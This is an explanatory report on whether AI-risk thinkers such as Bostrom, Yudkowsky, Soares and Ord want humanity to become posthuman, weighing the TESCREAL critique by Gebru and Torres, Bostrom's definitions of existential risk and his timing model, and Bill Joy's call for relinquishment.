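# Do people who warn about AI want humanity to become posthuman? Transhumanists and their opponents among AI-risk thinkers

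## What do critics say AI-risk thinkers want, and what do the terms mean?

AI-risk thinkers are people who argue publicly that advanced AI could end human life or human control of the future. Most of their warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. In a much-discussed account of what these thinkers want, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that seven overlapping movements share a wish for a posthuman future, and that much AI safety work serves that wish. A posthuman is a being whose capacities so far exceed present human limits that it no longer counts as human in the ordinary sense.

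Their name for the seven movements is TESCREAL, an acronym of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained it to general readers in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the pair's academic paper followed in the journal First Monday in 2024. The letters run roughly in the order in which the movements appeared:

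- Transhumanism: the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and that doing so is good. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
- Extropianism: the first organised form of modern transhumanism, a community of the late 1980s and 1990s that discussed AI, immortality and settling other planets.
- Singularitarianism: the belief that the "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, would be a good thing and that people should help to bring it about.
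- Cosmism: in the modern version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, the expectation that humans will merge with technology and so enter a new phase of evolution.
- Rationalism: a community devoted to better reasoning, which grew up around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- Effective altruism: the use of similar methods in ethics and charity, with the aim of doing as much good as possible.
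- Longtermism: the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present.

Torres treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism fit less easily, since one can state what each holds without mentioning posthumans. Gebru and Torres therefore link the seven through people and history as much as through doctrine. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, describes how they read the texts of leading figures and used investigative reporting to trace money between organisations. They also drew on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They argue that the bundle exemplifies a second wave of eugenics, which began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation.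 They also find in it the old preoccupation with IQ and a pattern of belief that they compare to religion, with paradise if AGI goes well and doom if it does not. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, also accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety "to evade accountability" for the harm its systems do now.

Torres (2026) argues in *AI Safety, Explained* that safety research came to serve a posthuman future. In this account, turning humanity into a new species and settling the universe would take extremely powerful technologies, above all superintelligence. Early transhumanists noticed that the same technologies might kill everyone. Banning them would remove the danger but also the posthuman future, which people who wanted that future found unacceptable. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", which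 Torres reads as covering any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. Never building superintelligence would then itself be an existential catastrophe, so the remaining option was to build it and make sure it was "aligned". Alignment ordinarily means making an AI system's aims agree with what people want or value, but Torres takes it to mean, in this tradition, that the AI delivers the utopia.

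Torres concludes that the ultimate aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" are "broadly pro-extinctionist", because posthumans would replace the present human species. Torres qualifies even this claim about the traditional field, so it does not extend to everyone who now works on the safety of AI systems.

Other critics make similar-sounding complaints that could all be sound even if no AI-risk thinker had ever wished to become posthuman. Someone could neglect present harms, for example, simply out of fear that everyone will die. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes the beliefs behind AGI as cult-like, but criticises people who sell AGI more than people who fear it. The leading example is the sales pitch for SpaceX's stock market launch. In NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026), Gebru complains that stories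 of extinction distract from present harms and from the humans responsible for them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the account of the movement's roots and objects that AI companies' safety frameworks leave out harms to Black and other marginalised people.

### Who belongs to the bundle

How many AI-risk thinkers the charge covers depends on how "TESCREAList" is defined, and Torres has defined it in several ways. The Truthdig article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses "most or all of this bundle", and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is loose enough to include someone who posts on LessWrong and gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists, because that person has links to two of the seven movements, whatever they think about posthumans.

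Torres has since adopted a stricter test, under which a TESCREAList must endorse what Torres calls a posthuman eschatology. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the final fate of humanity, and the posthuman kind is the belief that we ought to create one or more new posthuman species. These could be AI systems that replace us or radically altered versions of ourselves. Torres offers this test as a personal interpretation, which Gebru may not share, and accepts that it excludes some effective altruists. *TESCREAL*, Torres's entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, has a similar emphasis and places the creation of posthumans who spread beyond Earth at the core of the whole philosophy.

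The stricter test is an improvement because it makes clear what a critic must find out about a person before applying the label. But if wanting posthumans is a condition of membership, "TESCREALists want posthumans" is true by definition rather than a discovery about anyone. An AI-risk thinker who rejects posthumanity then falls outside the bundle and can't be a counterexample to claims about it, but is still a counterexample to the claim that warning about AI is inherently posthumanist. A critic who uses the narrow definition to exclude such people cannot then use the broad one to describe the whole field.

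In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes a movement that includes Bostrom; the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo; Nate Soares, who has long worked on AI risk alongside Yudkowsky; and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Under the stricter test, counting each of them requires evidence that they think posthumans ought to exist. There is plenty of such evidence for Bostrom, but resigning from an AI company over its dangers, as Coxon did, is not evidence of that view.

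### Three claims that are easy to run together

"AI-risk thinkers are posthumanists" can be a claim about history, about doctrine or about numbers.

Critics claim that concern about AI grew up in transhumanist circles. This is well supported for the part of the field that formed around Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both took part in the extropian movement. In 2000 Yudkowsky was arguing that the singularity was good and that people should help it along, and he turned to its dangers afterwards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company, according to the Religion News Service report *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). In the same report, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that the TESCREAL story leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. His objection is fair for the history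 of AI as a whole, but weaker for the origins of this particular worry. Still, people can come to reject the ideas they started with. Torres, by their own account, was an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and now opposes it.

The critics' case is much weaker for the doctrinal claim, which is that the arguments for AI risk need posthumanist values to work. Yudkowsky's central argument is that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and one doesn't need posthumanist values to think that outcome terrible. The technical part of the case is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which predicts that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. That prediction may be false, but it doesn't depend on any view about which beings ought to exist. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes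 a dependence in the opposite direction. Longtermists rely on the argument from AI to say which existential risks we face, so doubts about AI risk would weaken the case for longtermism.

The disputed values come in at two later points, in judging how bad a catastrophe would be and in deciding what to do once the danger has passed. A longtermist may hold, as Torres reports in the Truthdig article, that the worst part of the tragedy would be the loss of trillions of future lives rather than the eight billion deaths. Someone who wants a posthuman future will want superintelligence built eventually, but others may be content never to build it. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who warned of the same technologies in 2000, proposed giving them up, and Torres mentions his proposal as the obvious alternative that transhumanists refused. So the doctrinal claim is true of the conclusion that we must eventually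 build superintelligence, but not of the warning itself.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a similar point using philosophers' distinction between a concept and a conception. Nearly everyone accepts the *concept* of justice, but different groups hold different *conceptions* of it, which are worked-out versions that depend on their other beliefs. The ideas that critics attack under the name TESCREAL belong to one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in human history. Showing that this conception is objectionable doesn't discredit the concept of AI safety or rule out better conceptions of it.

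The claim that most people who warn about AI want a posthuman future goes somewhat further than Gebru and Torres do in their paper. Jaiswal quotes them as saying that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to AGI "even though not everyone associated with the goal" holds them. That concession is about people who build AGI, a group that only partly overlaps with those who warn about it. Settling the claim would require some sort of count, rather than a list of prominent names.

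### From curing disease to replacement by AI

"Wanting a posthuman future" can also mean several different wishes, and a person can hold some of them without the others. Even definitions of transhumanism differ. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the acronym from inside the rationalist community, defines it as the belief that we should develop and use technologies that would give people such things as indefinitely long lives, new senses or extraordinary mathematical skill. Torres defines it by what it would produce, a new and superior posthuman species. Somebody who hopes for a better memory and 120 healthy years is a transhumanist by Brennan's definition but may not be by Torres's.

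The mildest wish is to cure disease and so restore a sick person to normal health, which hardly anyone in this debate opposes. Next comes longer life. Altman has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to prolong life by rejuvenating the body. Torres counts this as transhumanism, while others would call it medicine, since ageing brings on so many diseases. If the aim is to live beyond the normal human span, it is a form of enhancement, which means using technology to raise human capacities or lifespan beyond the normal range. But a person can want the extra decades and still refuse enhanced abilities, such as those a brain implant might give. Enhancing abilities is the more ambitious aim. Elon Musk's company Neuralink, for example, has a stated mission of merging the brain with AI. People who oppose enhancement because they think it threatens human nature, dignity or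 equality are known as bioconservatives.

Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer. Unlike the milder steps, it requires a belief that a mind is fundamentally a pattern of information that could run on something other than a brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology treats this idea as central to transhumanism. Whether the upload would still be the same person is an open philosophical question, and much of the dispute about "extinction" depends on the answer. Speaking to RNS, Brennan accepted that Torres may believe an upload with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan, but rejected the inference that people who hope to be uploaded, and who see uploading as a way to avoid death, want humanity to die out.

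The most extreme position is successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even at the cost of human extinction. Torres points out that many people in the TESCREAL movement reject this and want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres thinks that this too would end with posthumans pushing ordinary humans aside. But it is a different wish, and someone who fights against replacement by AI may still want to become posthuman.

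The word "posthumanism" has two meanings that are easily confused. In debates about AI, it usually means the wish that posthumans should exist. In the humanities, it names an academic school that criticises human-centred thought, such as the habit of setting humans above other animals. Members of that school need not be interested in uploading people. Others have confused the two meanings by describing Torres, who opposes posthumanity, as a "critical posthumanist". In this report, the word has the first meaning unless the text says otherwise.

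### Warning about AGI and wanting posthumanity

Because the warning and the wish are separate, people can combine them in four ways, and there is a well-known figure for each.

| | Wants a posthuman future | Rejects a posthuman future |
|---|---|---|
| **Warns that AGI could end human life or human control** | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Émile P. Torres |
| **Does not give that warning** | Guillaume Verdon | Timnit Gebru |

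Torres considers Yudkowsky's and Verdon's visions of the future nearly identical. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the development of superintelligence, but he also hopes, in words Torres quotes, for a "glorious transhumanist future". Verdon is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development. On an early website, the movement professed "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Its supporters think the real existential threat is *failing* to accelerate.

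Gebru criticizes AI-risk thinkers, but she also opposes AGI. She and Torres call the attempt to build an all-purpose system inherently unsafe, and TIME describes her research into the ideologies behind that attempt and their links to eugenics. However, she does not argue that AGI will wipe out humanity, and she regards talk of extinction as a distraction.

Torres, who helped coin the acronym TESCREAL, told RNS that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres wants no posthuman future of any kind, and is therefore one of the clearest counterexamples to the idea that only posthumanists fear AGI.

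## Which AI-risk thinkers openly want a posthuman future, and why?

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have each written that they hope for a posthuman future, and each has warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide audience, thinks humanity at its best would probably become something different from what it is now. The critics' charge is therefore true of several of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. They differ in their reasons and in how long they think humanity should wait.

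### A disaster in which everyone survives

The wish for a posthuman future is plainest in the definitions Bostrom gave when he introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of this definition depends on what that life could become, which Bostrom describes in his four classes of existential disaster.

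| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence with the goal of solving a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity permanently loses its potential to become posthuman | A stable world government, perhaps religious or ecological, stops technological progress for good |
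| Shriek | Humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind makes itself vastly more intelligent and prevents anyone else from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value | Minds that do nothing but compete drive out minds that spend resources on play and other "hobbies" |

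Bostrom divides existential risks into four types, and mentions posthumans in his definitions of all but one, the "bang", which is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives, and people may be healthy, free and at peace. Bostrom still classes this as an existential risk alongside extinction, because their descendants will never be more than human.

Bostrom's list of crunches includes one that doesn't require a tyrant, "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world proves so difficult that nobody ever manages it. He also concludes that, given his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster. A permanent worldwide halt to technology would therefore be one too, even if people had agreed to it democratically.

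This matters because Bostrom's rule of thumb in the same paper, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", by which he means any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose that for the next million years ten billion people live in comfort, die at about ninety and have no way of becoming anything but human. Under Maxipok, that is not an okay outcome, though many people would call it a triumph.

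Torres's reading of the paper is therefore close to the text, except on superintelligence. Bostrom defines a crunch in terms of posthumanity, which people might in principle reach by other means, such as uploading. Never building superintelligence would count as a catastrophe under this definition only if there were no other way to become posthuman. Bostrom favoured building it early because he thought it would help against other dangers, and he expected that we would have to face its own dangers "at some point no matter what". Someone could accept his definition while rejecting those predictions.

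The word "permanently" also leaves room for considerable caution. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. He would have governments restrict the most dangerous nanotechnology, by force if necessary, until defences exist. He also wrote that crunches, which he judged much less likely than bangs, should not dominate our thinking.

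Later definitions dropped the word "posthuman". Goff (2025) gives Bostrom's 2013 version, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation", in which civilisation lasts a long time but gets stuck at a technological level far below the theoretical limit. In "flawed realisation", which resembles the old shriek, civilisation reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably bad way. The other two classes are extinction and "subsequent ruination", in which a mature civilisation loses its prospects.

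The new wording is easier to accept for someone who doesn't care about posthumans. They could want technological maturity because it would give ordinary humans better medicine and clean energy. But Bostrom still counts a permanent halt at today's level of technology as an existential catastrophe, which is the feature Torres objects to most. He also kept "Earth-originating intelligent life" as the thing to protect, which need not be human.

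Ord goes further and leaves technology out of the definition as well. *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. But in passages that appear in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably turn us into "something beyond the humanity of today", and that he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish". If he is right, permanently ruling out such a change would destroy part of our potential, so a crunch would still count as an existential catastrophe.

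Ord's definition leads to posthumanism only for people who share his view of flourishing. A Catholic bishop can agree with him that destroying humanity's potential would be the worst thing we could do, while believing that we would fulfill that potential by remaining fully human. The objection that the concept of existential risk has posthumanism built into it is therefore strong against Bostrom's 2002 paper but weak against Ord's definition. Ord counts as a posthumanist because of what he thinks flourishing would involve, and readers can reject that view while accepting the rest of his book.

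### Why Bostrom wants to be posthuman

Anyone who defines disaster to include staying human needs to argue that becoming posthuman would be good. Bostrom made that argument in two essays, "Transhumanist Values" and "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up".

"Transhumanist Values" compares us with chimpanzees, which can't understand human ambitions, philosophies or relationships because they lack the brains for them. Bostrom suggests that we may be similarly limited compared with beings of greater capacities. If so, the ways of living, thinking and feeling open to us are a tiny part of those possible, and some of the best may be beyond our reach. He concludes that people should have the opportunity to explore them. He also names global security as a basic condition of the project, since nobody can explore anything after an existential disaster. Transhumanists had unusually large hopes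 for the future that extinction would end, which helps to explain why they were among the first to worry about technology causing it.

In the other essay, Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being whose general capacity for health, thinking or emotion is far above anything a present human could reach without new technology. At least one of the three must be that high. This definition is undemanding, because a person who stayed fit for several centuries would meet it without any change of character or intellect. Bostrom argues that people already value their health, understanding and capacity for joy, and would usually like more of them, so it would be a strange coincidence if more stopped being good at exactly the highest level humans have reached so far.

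Bostrom then describes the result. The passage, which The American Scholar reprints, begins, "You have just celebrated your 170th birthday and you feel stronger than ever." In it, the reader has invented new art forms that use new senses and mental abilities, and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak.

The chimpanzee comparison is the weaker half of this case. It gives us reason to think there are goods we can't imagine, but there may also be harms we can't imagine, and we can't tell which we would encounter. At most, it supports careful exploration. The argument from familiar goods is better because it only extends a preference people already have.

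That argument depends on the 170-year-old still being you. Bostrom is offering the benefit to the reader, not proposing to replace the reader with somebody better. The American Scholar's essayist doubts that the beneficiary would be "us" in the strictest sense. This doubt is stronger against a wholesale redesign than against small steps, since nobody thinks that a person dies by acquiring a better memory. But enough small steps could produce a being with none of the original person's concerns, and people may dislike that result even if they like each step.

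Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist, objects on other grounds. He thinks limits are part of what makes a human life dignified. The essayist interprets him as defending the value of striving, which technology would diminish by giving us the good life without effort. This is an argument against a pill for musical genius, but it's less clear how it applies to the extra century, which would give people more time to strive.

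### What delay costs people who are alive now

People who hope to become posthuman themselves have a reason to hurry, as Bostrom noted in 2002. He wrote that if a desirable future should include as many as possible of the people then living, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a disaster for nearly all of them, unless medicine had kept them alive or cryonics (preserving the dead by freezing) had preserved them until then. He called the question of whether a desirable future should include them a deep problem about value, and did not resolve it.

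Bostrom returned to it 24 years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if we count only the interests of people who already exist. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and it leaves out the future generations who are central to most writing on existential risk. About 170,000 people already die every day, so he thinks building superintelligence should be compared to a dangerous heart operation rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

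His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

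(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to fix. The same calculation then gives a threshold of one third, or two thirds if those 60 years are also twice as good as present life.

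In Bostrom's next model, delaying launch gives people time to make AI safer, but others die during the wait. When the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch as soon as possible. Higher risks justify longer delays, but mostly of less than ten years. Delays are longest when safety improves at an intermediate speed, because very quick progress soon removes the danger and with very slow progress waiting reduces the risk little. Giving less weight to the distant future generally lengthens the delay, while a large improvement in the quality of life shortens it. For many settings he recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

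The 97% figure does not mean that anybody ought to accept that much risk. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to slightly more than 40 years, but few people would trade 40 certain years for that chance, let alone make the trade for everyone else. In later models, Bostrom allows for the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many, and he still finds that high risks are often worth taking.

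Leaving out future generations makes an even bigger difference. The idea of existential risk was meant to capture the loss of the whole human future, which counts for nothing here. Bostrom warns in a preface that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall, and he adds in a reply to a critic that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

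Bostrom's calculation relies on regrowing neurons, unclogging arteries and ending cancer. He mentions uploading as a more radical possibility, but his argument doesn't require it. Even without uploading, a person who stayed youthful for 1,400 years would be posthuman by the definition he gave in 2006, so for Bostrom the wish to be posthuman differs only in degree from the ordinary wish not to get old.

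In Bostrom's model, it is also best never to launch superintelligence if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes almost no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares believe we are close to that situation. They could therefore accept his model, including the value he gives to a rejuvenated life, and still refuse to build superintelligence now.

### Yudkowsky's argument from ordinary rescue

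Yudkowsky reached transhumanism from a starting point even closer to common sense. In his short essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), he repeatedly assures the reader that he is not asking a trick question.

1. It is good to save a six-year-old who is lying unconscious on a railway line, and good to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness.
2. The obvious principle behind both judgements is that life and health are good and that death and sickness are bad.
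3. This principle mentions no age. So it would also be good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, and to restore a 120-year-old to full vigour, if we knew how.
4. It mentions no technology either. A stretcher, penicillin, gene therapy and nanotechnology are all fine if they save the patient.
5. Intelligence works in the same way. If it is good to stop lead poisoning from lowering a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, then it is good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120, provided there are no harmful side effects.
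6. Nothing in these principles sets an upper limit. If a life of a million years is possible, it is desirable, and so is a mind that grows beyond the human range.

Yudkowsky concludes that transhumanism is "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound". He thinks it is simpler than the ordinary view, which needs an extra clause to explain why life stops being worth saving at some age.

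The argument is good at exposing a double standard. Someone who would rescue the child but refuse to treat a 150-year-old should be able to say at what age their answer changes and why. Replying that the treatment is new or that 150 is unnatural isn't enough, because people said similar things about treatments that most people now accept.

The last step is harder to defend. Yudkowsky asks for the exact point at which more life turns from good to bad, but a good can level off without turning bad, or be best in moderation. Sleep is good for people, but twenty hours a day would not be better than eight. A critic could hold that each additional century would be worth less than the one before, or that a life is partly shaped by having an end. Yudkowsky answers that an upper bound would be a special case and therefore "inelegant". Simplicity is a good reason to choose between two principles that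 fit our firm judgements equally well, but it's a poor guide to lives of a million years because hardly anyone has firm judgements about them.

Yudkowsky's examples also concern one person at a time. Someone can save the 95-year-old without having a view on what would happen to politics, inheritance or the birth rate if nobody died of old age. An opponent may agree that each rescue is good for the person rescued and still worry about the resulting society. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover that worry, but it does make the worry uncomfortable to act on, because doing so would mean letting somebody die.

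If the whole argument works, it clearly supports more than long life, because it also favors raising the sister's IQ. A person who goes on living, learning and adding to her abilities for thousands of years might grow into a posthuman by anyone's standard, and Yudkowsky would approve of every step.

The essay doesn't discuss uploading. The rule that we should save people in danger of dying would justify uploading a dying woman only if the upload would still be her, and people who accept all of Yudkowsky's examples can disagree about whether it would be.

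The argument gives even less support to creating new kinds of mind, because it is about rescuing somebody who already exists, and making a conscious machine rescues nobody. A person could think making one is good or reckless without having any view about the child on the railway line, so the wish to fill the future with strange new minds needs a different defence.

### Wanting superintelligence and demanding a halt

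In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, written with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, Soares (2022) says the best possible future would probably look "unrecognizably alien". He wants humanity to build and befriend very different minds, and also to become them, because he thinks they would realise our ideals better than our present brains can. He believes machines can be people and that digital people deserve the same respect as biological ones.

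In the essay, Soares ranks possible futures by how much of the future's potential value they keep. A "Weak Utopia" loses at least 5% of it. At the bottom of that band he places a future in which "glorious merely-human civilizations" fill all the parts of the universe we could reach, people lead fuller lives, and far fewer bad things happen for no reason. In a "Strong Utopia", which keeps at least 95% of the value, he expects minds very unlike ours.

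He thinks that humans who never enhanced themselves or built advanced AI would, if left in charge, produce drastically worse results than a friendly superintelligence could. But he expects the kind of AI that companies are now on course to build to do drastically worse than those humans, and even worse than a random alien species. He concludes that alignment is extremely important and that permanently giving up on superintelligence would be "a catastrophically bad idea". If humanity did go without it forever, he would suspect that a "permanent bioconservative dictatorship" had taken over.

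Soares gives two reasons for needing superintelligence. The first is defence against aliens. He guesses that humans who stayed as they are would have an 80% chance of eventually losing control of their part of the universe, with a 50% chance of losing it to aliens that evolved and a 30% chance of losing it to AI that aliens had built and failed to control. He presents these numbers as rough and unstable, and they depend on a chain of assumptions about how common intelligent life is, so they will change few people's minds about posthumanity. The second reason is that deciding what the future should look like is a subtle problem, which minds able to hold only a handful of things in working memory will handle badly. This is more persuasive, but it supports getting advice from smarter minds, which people could do while remaining human.

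Soares has also tried to correct the impression that he fears AI because it isn't human. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he writes that he would consider it a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand. But he expects the AI we are on track to build to leave a "bleak and desolate" universe with nobody in it to enjoy anything. He argues that concern for other minds is a human value that a machine will not acquire merely by becoming intelligent. When he warns that AI will destroy everything we value, he includes all the posthumans who might have existed.

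Yudkowsky and Soares write that they both dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures" and would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They say this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the same page, they implore readers to steer as far away as possible from superintelligence.

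These thinkers want superintelligence that does what its makers intended, but they oppose building it now because they believe that nobody yet knows how and expect any attempt with present methods to kill everyone. Their hope for a posthuman future strengthens their opposition, because a failed attempt would destroy that future along with the human one. Yudkowsky gave up his early enthusiasm for speeding up AI because he realised that it would not be aligned by default, but he kept his hopes for the technology.

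The two also answer the argument, which Bostrom makes in his 2026 paper, that delay would be too harmful to people alive today. They agree that if superintelligence were safe, delaying a cure for ageing would mean more deaths. But they think it isn't safe and would kill the people it was supposed to save. In the meantime, they recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medicine. For people who will die too soon to benefit from a cure, they suggest brain preservation, because they think an AI able to grant immortality could almost certainly restore a person from a well-preserved brain. They add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to risk their families' lives for a cure.

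Most of this depends on their estimate of the danger. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill us, hardly any benefit to the sick could justify building it. If the risk is 5%, delay does real harm to the sick, and brain preservation offers them little consolation, since nobody has yet revived a person from a preserved brain. The argument about consent applies whether the risk is 5% or 95%, and it would apply equally against anyone who imposed a posthuman future on people who didn't want one.

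The halt they propose might not be temporary. Bostrom observes in a note to his paper that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they apparently favour superintelligence after a very long delay, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. These positions are compatible, because a treaty without an end date can still be revoked. But the halt could become permanent by accident if the institutions enforcing it outlived the reasons for it, and Soares would regard that as a catastrophe. Supporting the treaty still makes sense for him because he thinks the alternative is near-certain death. A transhumanist who thinks the danger is lower might reasonably fear the treaty more.

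For now, Yudkowsky and Soares are on the same side as people who never want superintelligence. If someone found a convincing way to make it safe, Soares would want to build it, while opponents of a posthuman future would still have other reasons to oppose it.

### An argument among old friends

On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky discussed AI online with three transhumanists he had known since the 1990s. Natasha Vita-More, a futurist, organised the event for Humanity+, which was founded as the World Transhumanist Association. The others were Max More, a philosopher who had once replied to Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who has long advocated copying human brains into software. Vita-More's invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025), describes the four as longtime friends with different views. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a self-described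 member of the transhumanist camp, recalls that all four were influential on the Extropians mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

The four have very similar backgrounds, but they disagreed about nearly everything to do with building AI. Yudkowsky said that any superintelligence built with "black box" methods, which produce systems whose inner workings nobody understands, would kill everyone. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a ban and to be willing to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. More replied that *not* building AGI would also lead to deaths, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might prevent that.

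Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, gives more of the exchange. More asked why many AI systems, trained differently and under different pressures, should all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a system with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will look to you much like a system with one. More also feared that only an authoritarian world regime could enforce a ban, and he considered such a regime an existential threat in itself. A regime like that is very nearly the crunch that Bostrom described in 2002.

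Sandberg's position was between theirs. He thought the risks were real but hoped that several layers of imperfect safeguards would be enough, each covering holes in the others like stacked slices of Swiss cheese. He conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail. Vita-More preferred that humans merge with AI, and proposed a "bilateral" alignment in which people also take some account of what the machines prefer. She hosted the event but was not neutral. On her page for it, *Human+ AI*, she describes Yudkowsky's position as extreme and accuses him of treating speculation as prediction.

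According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky described the disagreement as "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". Much of the discussion supports this, since nobody defended staying human or wanted AI to kill people. He also expressed some hope about uploading a hundred "extremely paranoid" humans, who could cautiously improve one of their number and check the result. So the posthuman future he wants in 2026 includes uploading, which his 2007 essay did not defend.

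The four disagree more about predictions than about values, but better forecasts alone probably wouldn't bring them together, because some of their differences are about values. More and Yudkowsky could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much coercion a small reduction in risk would justify. They might also give different weight to people who are dying now and people who would live later, a choice Bostrom had to make before he could calculate anything.

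Transhumanists have long disagreed about this. A contributor to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) complained that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because he treats risk as a threat.

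## What did Bill Joy propose to give up, and was he arguing against transhumanism?

In April 2000 Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous kinds of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, along with some of the knowledge needed to develop them. He called this relinquishment. Most of his case concerns accidents and weapons, and a transhumanist could accept it and still hope to become posthuman. But Joy also thought that people who moved their minds into machines would probably lose their humanity, and he would have objected to that even if nothing went wrong. So one of the best-known early warnings about AI came from someone who did not want the future that Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped for.

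Joy was a technologist who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped create the programming language Java, and co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. He told the Computer History Museum (2011) that years of work on software that must never crash had taught him to plan for extreme events. In the same interview, he said he wrote his warning because there was "a lot of utopianism around" and people were overlooking the threats.

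### The transhumanists who alarmed him

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, was continuing an argument with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil thought people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always regarded such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of imagining and then building things. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. Joy felt sure Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

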